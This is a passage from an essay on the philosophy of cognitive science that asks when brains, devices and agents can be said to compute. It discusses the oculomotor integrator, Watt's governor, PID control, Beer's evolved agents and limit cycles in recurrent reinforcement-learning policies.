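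The fact that a policy is optimal also doesn't show how an animal produces it. The simulated catcher solves a difficult optimisation problem at every step. A fielder might have learned much the same policy through years of practice and now produce it with a rule as simple as Chapman's, at least for balls he can keep in view. In Marr's terms, Belousov and colleagues have given a good reason why the behaviour is appropriate, and one algorithm that would generate it. Aguado and López-Moliner add that the simulation works with positions in three-dimensional space and does not explain how a catcher gets them from the images on the retina.

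Rothkopf and Hayhoe suggest testing people with balls that come from behind and pass over their heads. The optimal-control model predicts that a runner will look back and forth between the ball and the way ahead, which the heuristics do not predict.

Ludwig's tennis ball differs from a long fly ball because it comes off the wall at close range, so his reaction time takes up much of the time available. According to the analysis of Belousov and colleagues, prediction helps in this situation. They also cite evidence that people anticipate where a bouncing tennis ball will hit the floor. Searle may therefore be right that Ludwig figures out where the ball is going to be, though the same description could be wrong for a dog running after a Frisbee. An experimenter could test this by changing the ball's path after the bounce, or hiding part of that path, and seeing where each dog goes.

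## The brain circuit that holds the eyes still

None of the catching experiments located a part of the brain that stores a landing point. Eye movements allow a more direct test of an attributed algorithm, because neuroscientists know roughly where the relevant circuit is and have recorded from it, damaged it and retrained it. The circuit keeps the eyes pointing wherever the last movement left them. Neuroscientists say it does this by integrating velocity commands, which means adding them up over time to get a position. A short equation also describes the circuit's activity, so we can ask what the word "integrates" adds to that description.

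### From a velocity command to a steady gaze

People shift their gaze about twice a second with rapid jumps called saccades. *Different roles for ipsilateral positive feedback and commissural inhibitory networks* (Inagaki and Hirata, 2015) describes how burst neurons in the brainstem trigger each jump with activity closely related to the eye's velocity. If the eye muscles received only this burst, the eye would jump and then slide back, because the tissue around it is elastic. The muscles also need a steady signal that depends on where the eye points. The course text *The Saccadic System* calls the two signals the pulse and the step, and both appear in the firing of the motor neurons that drive the muscles.

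The burst neurons supply the pulse but not the step. The engineer David Robinson proposed that a network in the brain produces the step by integrating the velocity signal. According to *The performance of mind*, researchers identified such a network about two decades later in the prepositus nuclei of the brainstem. Neuroscientists call it the oculomotor integrator.

Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, reports that people can hold their eyes at an arbitrary position for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness. The brain therefore cannot be relying on vision to correct any slippage, and steady gaze does not depend on sensations from the eye muscles either. Seung (1996), in *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, concludes that the brain stores a memory of eye position in the persistent firing of the integrator's neurons.

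### Feedback that almost cancels the decay

A neuron's activity normally dies away within a fraction of a second after its input stops. It can last longer if the neurons in a network excite one another. The simplest model treats the whole network as a single quantity r, the difference between its present firing rate and its rate when the eyes look straight ahead:

τ dr/dt = −(1 − w)r + I

Here τ is the time constant of the activity without feedback, w is the strength of the feedback and I is the input. Suppose that each unit of r holds the eye one degree to the right, and that the input is I = τv, where v is the commanded velocity in degrees per second. Dividing by τ gives

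dr/dt = v − r/T, where T = τ/(1 − w)

The first term adds up the velocity commands, and the second lets the total leak away. T is the effective time constant, the time r takes to fall to 37 per cent of its value when there is no input. With τ = 0.1 seconds, T is 0.1 seconds without feedback and 20 seconds when w = 0.995.

A command of 400 degrees per second that lasts 0.05 seconds therefore raises r by almost exactly 20, and the eye stays near 20 degrees after the command ends. The order of the commands hardly matters. A jump of 10 degrees to the right and one of 4 degrees to the left leave the eye about 6 degrees to the right, whichever comes first.

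The feedback has to be very precise for this to work. The table gives the position of an eye that starts at 20 degrees and receives no further commands or corrections.

| Feedback w | Effective time constant | Position after 1 s | Position after 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 s | 7.4° | 0.1° |
| 0.95 | 2 s | 12.1° | 1.6° |
| 0.99 | 10 s | 18.1° | 12.1° |
| 0.995 | 20 s | 19.0° | 15.6° |
| 1.005 | none, because activity grows | 21.0° | 25.7° |

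If w falls by 1 per cent from 0.995, the time constant T drops from 20 seconds to less than 7. If w rises by 1 per cent, the eye runs away from the centre. Even when T is 20 seconds, the eye drifts more than half of the way back to the centre in that time. To drift no more than a tenth of the way, it would need a T of about 190 seconds and a w of about 0.9995.

If w were exactly 1, r would stay wherever the input left it. For a network of many neurons, Seung describes this as a line of fixed points. Each point is a pattern of firing that sustains itself and holds the eye at one position. The line is an attractor if the network returns to it after a disturbance pushes the firing off it. Such a network is fragile. If 15 neurons contributed equally to a w of 0.995 and one of them died, T would fall to 1.4 seconds. *How the brain keeps the eyes still* suggests that learning keeps the feedback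 tuned.

### Damage and retraining

The equation predicts that when the feedback is too weak, the eye will drift towards a single resting point at a speed of r/T, twice as fast from 20 degrees as from 10. Engineers call an integrator with too little feedback leaky and one with too much unstable. Okamura, Baker and Hirata (2011), in *Monocular eye position specificity in the oculomotor neural integrator*, write the perfect integrator as 1/s and the imperfect one as 1/(s + a), where a is positive for a leak and negative for instability. In the equation above, a equals 1/T.

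Crawford and Vilis (1993) write in *Modularity and parallel processing in the oculomotor integrator* that most earlier experiments were based on the assumption that the real integrator reacts to damage in this way, as if it were one mathematical integrator. They proposed that it is instead made up of several modules working in parallel. Inagaki and Hirata cite evidence from later experiments that researchers can modify an eye's ability to hold its gaze towards the nose separately from its ability to hold it towards the temple, which a single r and a single w would not allow.

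*Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* used light to switch neurons on or off in the zebrafish integrator. Earlier models had generally assumed that noise makes the eye wander at random along the line of fixed points. In this paper's model, the network's return to the line also carries the eye towards the centre. With enough noise, the eye drifts to the centre at the same speed from every position. The circuit would then have one resting state instead of a line of them, and its drift would not match the r/T of a simple leak. Measuring the drift from several positions could therefore show that "leaky integrator" is only an approximation, even for a fish whose gaze looks steady in ordinary conditions.

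Experimenters can also change how well the integrator works without damaging it. Okamura and colleagues report that training with altered visual feedback can make it leaky or unstable. Suppose that whenever a fish looks to one side, the scene slides back towards the centre. The image on its retina then slips if its eyes stay still but remains steady if they drift with the scene, so a leaky integrator suits this environment better than a perfect one.

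A related effect occurs in people. Tyson and Otero-Millan, in *A computational model of neural adaptation in the gaze holding system*, report that looking far to one side for a long time can change both how leaky the integrator is and where the eyes come to rest. When the person looks elsewhere, the eyes drift back towards where they had been looking and then jump away again.

The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to correct movements, may do the retuning. *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation*, a recent theoretical paper, suggests that visual errors reach the cerebellum and drive the adjustment of the feedback. The paper models how the cerebellum could learn the adjustment first and the integrator could take it over later. This account of the learning is still a hypothesis, supported by a mathematical model.

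### The reflex that turns the eyes against the head

The integrator also contributes to the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which steadies the gaze when the head moves. Suppose a person looking at a road sign turns her head to the right at 30 degrees per second for half a second. The semicircular canals of her inner ear signal the velocity of her head, and her eyes turn 15 degrees to the left in their sockets. When her head stops, the velocity signal soon stops too, but the integrator supplies the signal that holds her eyes 15 degrees to the left so that they stay on the sign.

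Searle mentioned this reflex in his lecture on Ludwig, when he proposed explaining behavior by a mechanism and its benefit to the animal instead of by unconscious rules. He had already made that proposal in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990), which Block and Bridgeman replied to. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he applies it to someone driving on a bumpy road, who seems to follow the rule "Make eye movements equal and opposite to head movements".

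Searle grants that the rule makes real predictions, since an animal could instead steady its gaze by moving its head, as an owl must because its eyes are fixed in their sockets. He also grants that the behaviour is flexible, copes with an unlimited number of combinations of movements, and changes if the person puts on magnifying spectacles. But he thinks the rule-following is only "as-if". Signals travel from the inner ear along the eighth cranial nerve, then through two pathways in the brainstem and cerebellum, one of which can learn, to the eye muscles. He compares this mechanism to the hormone auxin, which turns a plant's leaves towards the sun although the plant has no wish to survive.

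Searle is right that nothing along this route needs to understand a rule. But the spectacles show that one description of the behaviour can be more accurate than another even if nobody follows either. Through lenses that double the size of the image, a turn of the head shifts the image about twice as far, so the eyes have to turn about twice as far to keep it steady. "Move the eyes equally and oppositely" then gives the wrong answer, while "change the size of the eye movement until the image stops slipping" gives the right one. Like Searle's two rules for driving in Britain, the two descriptions agree in ordinary life but not in every situation.

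In Searle's replacement, the mechanism moves the eyes, and this movement keeps the image stable. Neither claim predicts which way the reflex will change once the lenses are on. To predict that, he would have to add that slip of the image adjusts the pathway that can learn. This addition specifies an intermediate variable and a procedure that reduces it, which is an algorithm in the broad sense, and it doesn't require the neurons to understand anything.

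In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (2002), Searle makes the bolder claim that nobody would accept a computational explanation of a brain function once they understood its neurobiology. His example is a classic study of the frog's eye, which describes how nerve fibres respond to moving edges and doesn't mention a program. The oculomotor integrator is a counterexample. Robinson proposed the computation before anyone had found the circuit, and neuroscientists who now record from its neurons still say that it integrates. Whether they are right to do so depends on what the word "integrates" adds to the explanation.

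### What "it integrates" adds to the equation

Saying "it integrates" adds no prediction about r if we already have the equation and the values of τ and w. The equation already gives the effect of every command, the speed of the drift and what happens when the feedback weakens. If explaining meant only making such predictions about this one circuit, "integrates" would just be another label for what the equation describes.

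Calling the circuit an integrator does add a standard for judging it. The equation holds for both w = 0.995 and w = 0.9, and nothing in it marks the second value as a fault. Someone who calls the circuit an integrator treats r/T as an error and can explain why the gaze holds when that error is small. The position of an eye is the integral of its velocity, so a signal that integrates velocity commands matches the position the eye has reached. The description also covers circuits with quite different parts. Robinson could use it to predict that the brain contained a position signal separate from the burst, without knowing which neurons carried it.

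Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, write a similar equation for large populations of neurons and say that such a population performs a computation. But a leaking water tank can obey the integrator's equation too, if r is the water level, v is the rate at which inflow raises it, and the leak has a time constant of 20 seconds. The tank adds up inflow just as the circuit adds up velocity commands, but nobody would say that the tank computes eye position.

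Goldfish also have a second integrator, which stores the relative velocity of the head and the visual surroundings and helps to stabilise the gaze during and after continuous motion. *Eye position and eye velocity integrators reside in separate brainstem nuclei* used single-neuron recordings to show that the two integrators occupy neighbouring areas that do not overlap. Inactivating each area with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, caused the faults in eye movement that the experimenters expected if the fish processes position and velocity separately. Even if both circuits had a time constant of 20 seconds, only one would compute eye position.

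### Why this circuit computes eye position

Egan would say that the mathematical function alone can't settle this. In what she calls function-theoretic explanation, a scientist identifies a well-understood function that the system computes, then explains how computing it amounts to exercising some ability in the system's normal environment. The function doesn't specify the ability or the environment, so the same mathematics can apply to a tank, an eye and an ant that keeps track of the way back to its nest. The brainstem circuit's surroundings tie it to gaze. The circuit receives the commands that move the eyes, its output reaches the eye muscles, and most of the visible world stays where it is, so holding the eye still keeps the image still.

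This explains success very well, and the retrained goldfish support it, because the same integration hinders the fish when the scene moves. Egan is less definite about the words "eye position". She regards statements about what a circuit represents as a gloss that helps people connect the mathematics with the ability, and she thinks the theory itself doesn't require them.

Shagrir (2012), in *Structural representations and the brain*, gives representation a larger role. A structural representation has internal relations that match relations among the things it represents, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. The philosopher William Ramsey had suggested that older theories of cognition rely on such representations but newer ones do not. Shagrir replies that computational neuroscience also relies on them, citing research on the oculomotor system. The eye's position is the integral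 of its velocity, and the circuit's step signal is the integral of its pulse signal, so the circuit mirrors a relation in the world.

Mirroring explains why integrating the velocity is appropriate here and, say, squaring it is not. It does not by itself exclude the tank or a car's mileage counter, because the tank's level and the counter's reading are also integrals and so mirror the same relation. Shagrir's answer works only if the pulse and the step correspond to the velocity and position of this animal's eyes. The best evidence that they do is their connections to the eye muscles.

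The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver hold that a model explains a phenomenon to the extent that its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisation in the mechanism, and the dependencies between its variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. Kaplan argues that without this requirement, we could not distinguish a model of how the brain does something from a model of how it might have done it. Egan objects that Seung's model explains gaze-holding even though it posits an integrator without matching the variables of the computation to parts of the neural hardware. She reports Kaplan's reply that only some variables have to match, so an incomplete model can give a partial explanation.

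The simple equation does fairly well by this standard. Burst neurons supply v, persistent firing in the brainstem corresponds to r, and the connections among the neurons determine w. The standard also gives the clearest answer to which goldfish circuit handles position, because each nucleus has its own neurons and fails in its own way. But a model of a damaged circuit with w = 0.9 can match that circuit's parts just as closely as a model of a healthy circuit matches its parts. Matching the parts shows that the gaze will drift, but something else has to make the drift count as a failure.

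Rusanen and Lappi think the task does this, and conclude that computational explanation is not mechanistic. Mechanistic explanations of the relevant kind always explain a system's ability by its parts, but Rusanen and Lappi point out that cognitive scientists also explain the parts by the ability. For example, a scientist may say that a cluster of neurons has certain connections because it computes a certain quantity. Similarly, the integrator's feedback is so close to 1 because holding the gaze requires a lasting signal.

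A mechanist can reply that this answer is shorthand for a causal history. If the image's slipping adjusts the connections, then weak feedback made the image slip, the slip strengthened the feedback, and this continued until the gaze held. The task did not act on the neurons from a higher level. This reply seems right about causes, and it weakens the claim that Rusanen and Lappi have found a separate kind of explanation. But the history makes sense of the connections only when we add that the changes all made the image steadier.

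This history is also the best explanation of why the circuit computes eye position and the tank does not. A falling water level doesn't change the size of the hole, so the leak is a fault only to someone who wants the water. In the fish, a drifting gaze leads to changes in the circuit that reduce the drift, whether or not anyone is watching. Searle would call this another physical process, and he holds that all standards for the brain's unconscious workings exist only from our point of view. Even if we reserve the word "error" for conscious agents, knowing this process lets us predict how the circuit will change when the fish's surroundings are still and when they move.

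### How the signal persists

None of this explains how the activity lasts, and neither does replacing the word "integrator" with "prepositus nucleus". *Box-and-arrow explanations need not be more abstract than neuroscientific mechanism descriptions* (2014) makes this point about a related reflex, in which the eyes follow a moving scene. Breaking a component into interacting parts adds detail about how it works, but giving its anatomical name only changes the vocabulary, so a biological description can also be a relabelling.

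Many combinations of parts give a time constant of 20 seconds. One circuit might have a τ of 0.1 seconds and feedback of 0.995. Another might consist of neurons whose own activity takes 20 seconds to decay, with no feedback at all. The two circuits integrate equally well and match the same simple algorithm of adding each velocity command to a running total. If an experimenter blocked the connections among the neurons, the first circuit's time constant would fall to 0.1 seconds and the second's would not change.

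Slow connections between neurons could also reduce how precise the feedback must be. *The performance of mind* reports that the integrator's network contains NMDA synapses, which make the currents at these connections last about 100 times longer. If τ were a thousandth of a second, a 20-second time constant would require a w of 0.99995. If τ were 100 times longer, w would need to be 0.995, which is still demanding but much easier to maintain.

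The feedback could take at least two forms. Neurons on the same side of the brainstem might excite one another, or the two sides might inhibit each other. In the second case, more activity on the left would reduce activity on the right, and the weaker inhibition from the right would keep the left active. Inagaki and Hirata describe both networks as candidates and say that their contributions to the persistent firing were still unknown. Cutting only the connections between the two sides would distinguish the two possibilities. The gaze should drift much faster if mutual inhibition sustains the signal, and hold almost as well as before if each side sustains its own.

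## A steam-engine governor and recurrent controllers described by their dynamics

An equation predicts how far the eyes will drift when the brain's eye-position integrator leaks, without assuming that the circuit computes anything. Some philosophers of cognitive science think explanations of behaviour should usually take this form. They treat an agent as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that change together over time according to a law, and they doubt that it computes. Their best-known example is the governor, an eighteenth-century device that keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed.

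### Watt's governor

A steam engine speeds up when its load lightens and slows down when its load increases. James Watt fitted his engines with a governor to reduce these changes in speed. Leine (2004), in *The Watt Governor*, dates the governor to 1787, and Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, notes that windmills already used the same technology.

The engine turns a vertical spindle. Two arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle and swing outwards as it turns faster. A linkage connects the arms to the valve that lets in steam. If the engine runs too fast, the arms rise and partly close the valve, so the engine slows down. If it runs too slowly, the arms fall and the valve opens.

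Let θ be the angle between an arm and the spindle, and let ω be the speed of the engine. The spindle turns n times as fast as the engine, l is the length of an arm, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and r measures the friction in the joints. The arm then obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

The left side is the arm's angular acceleration. On the right, the rotation throws the arm outwards, gravity pulls it back down, and friction resists any movement. When the arm is raised and steady, the rotation and gravity terms balance, which gives

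cos θ = g / [l(nω)²]

If the arms are half a metre long, a spindle speed of 5 radians per second (about 48 turns a minute) holds them at 38 degrees, and a speed of 6 radians per second holds them at 57 degrees. Below about 4.4 radians per second they hang straight down.

The equation also predicts that a governor with arms 0.6 metres long would raise them to 49 degrees at 5 radians per second. More friction would not change the resting angle, but it would change how the arms reach it. With too little friction, they overshoot, the valve overcorrects, and the engine can speed up and slow down repeatedly, a fault that engineers call hunting. To predict hunting, we need a second equation for the engine, in which θ affects how ω changes by setting the valve opening, so that θ and ω each appear in the equation for the other.

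### A governor that works in steps

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder described another way to regulate the engine. According to Bechtel, his imagined computational governor would go through these steps:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate how far to move the valve.
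4. Move the valve if necessary, and start again.

A machine built on this plan would have a separate component for each task, and the components would pass one another representations of speed and pressure. Van Gelder thinks that representation, computation, step-by-step operation and division into components usually occur together. In his view, Watt's governor has none of them and still controls the engine's speed, so cognition might not need them either. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science*, Van Gelder (1998) sums up the resulting view as "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" and defends it as an empirical hypothesis that competes with the computational one.

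An engineer could tell the two governors apart without opening them up.

| Change | Watt's governor | Stepwise governor |
|---|---|---|
| The load becomes permanently heavier | the engine settles at a lower speed | the engine returns to the desired speed |
| The speed changes briefly between two measurements | the arms start to move at once | nothing happens |
| The pressure gauge gives a false reading | nothing happens, since no part uses a gauge | the valve moves by the wrong amount |

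The result for the heavier load follows from the balance equation. The engine needs more steam, so the valve has to open wider. It does so only if the arms hang lower, which requires the spindle to turn more slowly. The stepwise governor, by contrast, keeps correcting until it measures the desired speed.

Van Gelder is therefore right that the stepwise algorithm is a false description of Watt's governor, not merely an unnecessary one. But "let the arm angle follow the speed, and let the valve follow the arm angle" also describes a procedure with an intermediate variable, and it fits the governor well. To reject this description too, van Gelder needs a reason to deny that the arm angle stands for the speed.

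### Whether the arm angle represents the speed

Van Gelder accepts that a representation is a state that stands in for something else and so helps a system behave appropriately towards it. He points out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that these explanations rely on the idea without using the word. A valve cannot respond directly to a flywheel's speed, so Watt added arms that convert the speed into a position that a linkage can use.

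The two philosophers agree that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough to make the angle represent the speed. Bechtel thinks a representation also needs a user, which here is the valve. Watt designed the governor so that the valve would respond to the angle as an indicator of speed.

Van Gelder also denies that the arm angle properly correlates with the speed. The arms take time to move, so the angle lags behind whenever the speed changes. If the spindle suddenly speeds up from 5 to 6 radians per second, the arms are still at 38 degrees for a moment, the right angle for the old speed. Bechtel regards this as ordinary misrepresentation. He follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that a state can represent something because of its function, even if it rarely or never performs that function. An instrument designed to detect radiation leaks would represent a leak every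 time its alarm went off, even if all its alarms were false.

Van Gelder's deepest objection is that the speed and the angle continuously determine each other, which he considers too subtle a relationship for the concept of representation to capture. Bechtel sees no reason why a state cannot stand in for something that it also affects. A car's speedometer, for example, stands in for the car's speed and also affects it when the driver reads it and slows down.

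Intervening on the arms supports Bechtel's view. If someone lifts them to 57 degrees while the spindle is turning at 5 radians per second, the valve moves to its position for 6 radians per second, and the engine slows down. The arms are a poor guide to the spindle's speed only at low speeds, where they hang straight down whatever the speed is.

However, Bechtel's definition makes representations very common, as he acknowledges. He finds them even in fermentation, where the presence of the molecule ADP carries the information that a cell needs more energy. If almost every regulated system contains representations, hearing that a brain contains some is not very informative compared with hearing which quantity a particular state stands in for. For example, someone who thought the governor's arm angle stood in for steam pressure would wrongly expect the arms to stay up when a brake slowed the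 flywheel but the pressure stayed high.

### Laws, parts and controllers

Bechtel thinks dynamicists differ from other cognitive scientists more in the kind of explanation they give than in their view of representation. A mechanistic explanation divides a system into components and shows what each one contributes. A covering-law explanation derives what happened from a general law and the starting conditions, as when a physicist derives the temperature of a gas from its pressure and volume.

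The governor is an awkward example for someone who opposes dividing systems into components, because it divides easily. Steam turns the flywheel, rotation raises the arms, and the linkage moves the valve. Bechtel finds a better example in Townsend and Busemeyer's theory of decision-making. Its equations relate quantities such as the value a person attaches to a consequence and her preference for an action, which are not parts of the person that act on one another. But we can use the equations to work out what she would choose if she valued the consequences differently, so Bechtel regards them as an explanation by laws. They don't explain how her brain comes to follow those laws, and he thinks mechanistic research can explain this without making the laws redundant.

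Eliasmith (2010), in *How we ought to describe computation in the brain*, is less satisfied with models of this kind. He objects that dynamicists rely on "lumped parameters", high-level quantities that make a model match behaviour but do not correspond in any standard way to things an experimenter can change, so the models reveal little about the effects of interventions. He also thinks computational descriptions suit the brain badly. They work best for systems with clearly separate states, and they usually ignore noise. The brain also does not divide into a memory and a processor as most computers do.

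Eliasmith prefers control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how one system keeps another in a desired state. Control theorists call the first system the controller and the second the plant. Their equations can include noise, and Eliasmith argues that the variables in them map fairly simply onto the measured properties of neurons.

His complaint about lumped parameters does not apply to the governor's equation, because an engineer can change the length of the arms or the friction in the joints. By the interventionist standard, the equation therefore explains the arms' behaviour. A curve fitted to a week's record of the arm angle would only describe the behaviour, because it would not predict the effect of longer arms.

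Control theory adds the fact that one part of the system regulates another. The equations for the speed and the angle don't identify which part is the controller, but an engineer gives that name to the arms and the valve because their job is to keep the engine steady. Eliasmith expects control theory to give the best general account of the brain, but he does not claim that every other description is false or useless, so his argument does not rule out an algorithmic description of a particular agent.

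### Feedback control recast as inference

Engineers can stop an engine from settling at the wrong speed by giving the controller a memory of past errors. A standard design is the PID controller, whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative. If e is the desired speed minus the actual speed, the controller sets the valve opening u to

u = K_P e + K_I ∫ e dt + K_D de/dt

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D determine how strongly the controller responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The accumulated error remains when e reaches zero, so it can hold the valve open wide enough for a heavy load while the engine runs at exactly the desired speed.

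In 2019 Manuel Baltieri and Christopher Buckley showed that the same controller can come out of Bayesian inference, a method of weighing evidence according to its reliability. A simplified version of their derivation starts from a model in which the speed is at its desired value and is not changing. The mismatch between this model and the measurements is

F = ½[p₀e² + p₁(de/dt)² + p₂(d²e/dt²)²]

Each p is a precision, which is 1 divided by the variance that the model assigns to that kind of error. Suppose that the controller changes u in whatever direction reduces F, and that it treats an increase in u as reducing e and each of its rates of change by the same amount. Then

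du/dt = p₀e + p₁ de/dt + p₂ d²e/dt²

Integrating both sides gives back the PID controller, with K_I = p₀, K_P = p₁ and K_D = p₂. A controller with K_I = 0.5, K_P = 2 and K_D = 0.1 therefore corresponds to assumed variances of 2, 0.5 and 10.

As long as these constants stay fixed, the inferential description only relabels the original formula and predicts exactly the same valve movements. It adds an explanation if the controller also estimates the precisions from its own measurements, which is how Baltieri and Buckley propose to tune the constants. An engineer could test for this by making the speed sensor noisier. A controller that estimates precisions should begin to respond more weakly to the same error, while an ordinary PID controller should respond as before.

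The PID formula contains no explicit model of the engine, but a controller designed without a model can still end up with one. If engineers train a neural network to move a robot's arm without giving it a model of the arm, training may build something equivalent into the network's parameters. To find out, an experimenter would have to look for internal states that anticipate the arm's movements and test whether altering them changes the network's commands.

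### Algorithms without steps

Even if the arm angle represents the speed, the governor may not run an algorithm. Brette argues in *What is computational neuroscience?* that an algorithm needs discrete steps. A pasta recipe is loosely an algorithm because it gives separate instructions, such as adding the pasta when the water boils, but the boiling itself is not algorithmic. Anyone who attributes an algorithm to a system therefore has to say which operations count as elementary. Brette thinks that without this requirement, "algorithm" means only a description of how something works, which scientists already call a "model."

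Brette compares a row of dominoes with a tent. If someone pushes the first domino, the others fall one after another, like the steps of an algorithm. If someone pushes the tent, its fabric, poles and ropes all pull on one another at once until it settles. Physics can describe this unambiguously, but not as a sequence of instructions. He considers the brain more like the tent, because its neurons interact continuously with one another and with the world.

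In *Brains as Computers*, Brette (2022) applies the argument to Watt's governor and says that feedback control is not in general an algorithm. The motion of the planets follows laws, but it is not an algorithm either. He also discusses the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for a neuron's voltage. A computer can simulate the model by advancing it in small time steps, but a real neuron's voltage does not change in those steps.

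In the same article, Brette answers Richards and Lillicrap, who had argued that the dispute over whether brains are computers is semantic, with each side right by its own definition. On their account, computer scientists use "computer" for any physical machine that could in theory compute every computable function, and brains meet that definition. Other academics often use the word for devices that process inputs passively and one step at a time, which brains do not do.

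Brette replies that "in theory" leaves out the most important requirement. One could in theory assemble a large pile of electronic components into a circuit for any computable function, but the pile is not a computer until it includes something that builds the circuit from a user's instructions. Similarly, someone might in theory rewire a cat's brain to make it play chess, but the cat cannot reprogram itself to do that.

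Isaac argues in *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation* that opponents of computation put too much weight on intuitions about simple systems such as the governor. He suggests comparing cognition with analog computers instead, such as the MONIAC, which modelled a national economy with flowing water. The water moved continuously rather than in discrete steps. People call the MONIAC a computer because the amounts of water stood for amounts of money.

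Richards and Lillicrap are right that much of the disagreement is about words. A fielder who cancels the ball's optical acceleration adjusts his running continuously, so Brette would say that he follows a model and not an algorithm. The experiments with impossible balls would have had the same results whichever word we used. But whether a process has discrete steps is a matter of fact, and it can affect how the process behaves, as with a governor that misses anything that happens between two measurements. Which intermediate variables a fielder's brain uses is also a factual question, and we can't settle it by defining "computer".

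Brette's objection is weaker against artificial networks, because he accepts that formal neural networks are algorithmic. A recurrent policy computes its next hidden state with a fixed series of arithmetic operations, so it runs an algorithm even in his strict sense. But this arithmetic is the same before and after training, apart from the parameter values. When researchers say that an agent has learned to plan a route, they mean a procedure with much larger steps.

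Brette also says formal networks are mappings from inputs to outputs and not dynamical systems. That is true of a network without memory, but a recurrent network has a hidden state that changes over time, so it is a dynamical system as well as an algorithm.

### An agent that catches circles

The computer scientist Randall Beer applied the dynamical approach to a simulated agent that does more than regulate one quantity. The agent moves left and right while objects fall towards it, and it has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven sensors measure the distance to the object along different lines. They feed five interconnected neurons, which drive two motor neurons, and the activity of all the neurons changes continuously. An evolutionary procedure, not Beer, set the connections by repeatedly varying the networks that performed best.

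The agent that Beer analysed in 2003 moves back and forth beneath a falling object before staying there or moving away, so its movements affect what its sensors receive next. Beer first studied the agent's neural network, its body and the object as a single system. He then separated the agent's contribution from the environment's, and finally asked how the properties of the neurons produce the agent's contribution.

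This approach can predict behavior in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose an experimenter replaces a falling circle with a diamond halfway down. The agent's position and neural activity at that moment determine whether it still has time to move away, and the equations for the coupled system show which combinations lead to a catch. If the agent instead identified the object once and stored the result, it should catch the diamond whenever the replacement came after the identification, however much time remained.

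Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, argue that models like Beer's can correct mistaken assumptions about which behaviours involve internal representations, and that these models can be explanatory because they provide dynamical explanations. A simulated agent can show that telling shapes apart does not require a certain kind of process, though it cannot show how any real animal does it.

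In 2015 Beer and Paul Williams compared dynamical and informational explanations of another evolved agent, which encountered two objects in succession and had to compare their sizes. Information theory measures how much a neuron's state reduces uncertainty about something else, such as the size of the first object. Beer and Williams used it to trace where the agent kept information about the first object and when this information combined with information about the second. Their dynamical analysis showed how the first object moved the network into different states, from which the second object led to different actions.

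These two accounts can both be true, since they describe different aspects of the same events. Each also explains something that the other leaves out. A neuron can carry information about size that no other part of the agent uses, like the lamp on the ball-catching robot. The dynamical equations show whether changing that neuron would alter what the agent does. But they do not identify the neuron's activity as a record of the first object's size, which someone needs to know to predict how a larger object would have changed the outcome.

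### Recurrent policies that settle into cycles

Beer's networks were small enough for one person to study in detail. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for similar structure in much larger networks. Their agents attempt the same maze or game level several times in a row. After each successful attempt, the environment returns the agent to the start without resetting its hidden state. The agent can therefore use what happened in earlier attempts without any change to its parameters.

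Each maze is a ten-by-ten grid with obstacles in about 30 per cent of its cells, and the agent sees only the three-by-three block around it. The games come from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels, and in these the agent sees a small colour picture. Li and colleagues used two very different training methods. Evolution strategies make random changes to the parameters and favour those that work, while PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, calculates which small changes should increase the reward. They also used three kinds of recurrent network, namely a simple one, a GRU (which has gates that control what its memory keeps) and Mamba, a more recent design.

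After a few attempts, a trained agent usually repeats the same route, and its hidden state goes round a closed loop once per attempt. Li and colleagues combine the environment's state and the hidden state into a joint state, just as an engineer treats the governor and the engine as one system. They conclude that the loop is a limit cycle, a closed path to which a system returns after a small disturbance.

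To measure this stability, they ran each agent twice, with a tiny difference between the runs, and recorded the distance δ between the two joint states at each step. The average of

log(δ_{t+1}/δ_t)

is negative if the runs come together and positive if they move apart. At an average of −0.01, for example, the distance halves about every 69 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the values for trained networks were mostly below zero, and those for networks with random parameters were above zero. Li and colleagues report these measurements for GRUs in the mazes and for GRUs and Mamba networks in the game Jumper. The evidence for the simple network consists of plots of its loops.

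A short proof explains why the cycles occur. Suppose a network receives the same T observations on every attempt, and each update multiplies the distance between any two hidden states in a region by at most c, where c is less than 1. One attempt then multiplies the distance by at most c^T. If c is 0.95 and an attempt takes 20 steps, at most 36 per cent of the original distance remains after one attempt, and about 0.6 per cent after five. All the hidden states that started in the region therefore converge to the same cycle.

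The proof doesn't depend on what the network computes. An agent that stored a map of the maze and one that stored only a list of turns would both settle into a cycle under these conditions. A cycle is therefore weak evidence about which algorithm an agent uses.

A cycle that sustains itself depends on training as well as on the resets, which keep returning the agent to the same place. To test whether the resets were enough on their own, Li and colleagues started a trained network from 100,000 random hidden states and fed it the observations from a recorded run. Most of the resulting cycles produced the wrong actions, which in the real maze would take the agent off the route and stop the observations from repeating. Only a few clusters of cycles produced actions that would make the same observations repeat, and Li and colleagues found no such clusters in random networks.

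The cycles do help predict how agents respond to disturbances. When Li and colleagues altered the hidden state mid-run, agents in the mazes and in most of the games soon returned to their cycle. An agent that merely counted its steps and looked up the next move would behave differently, because nothing would correct an altered count. In Bossfight and Bigfish, however, the hidden state took much longer to come near a stable pattern. Li and colleagues' explanation of the cycles would lead us to expect this because, as they point out, enemies and fish in these games move independently of the agent, so the observations repeat less regularly.

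### What the cycles leave open about the maze

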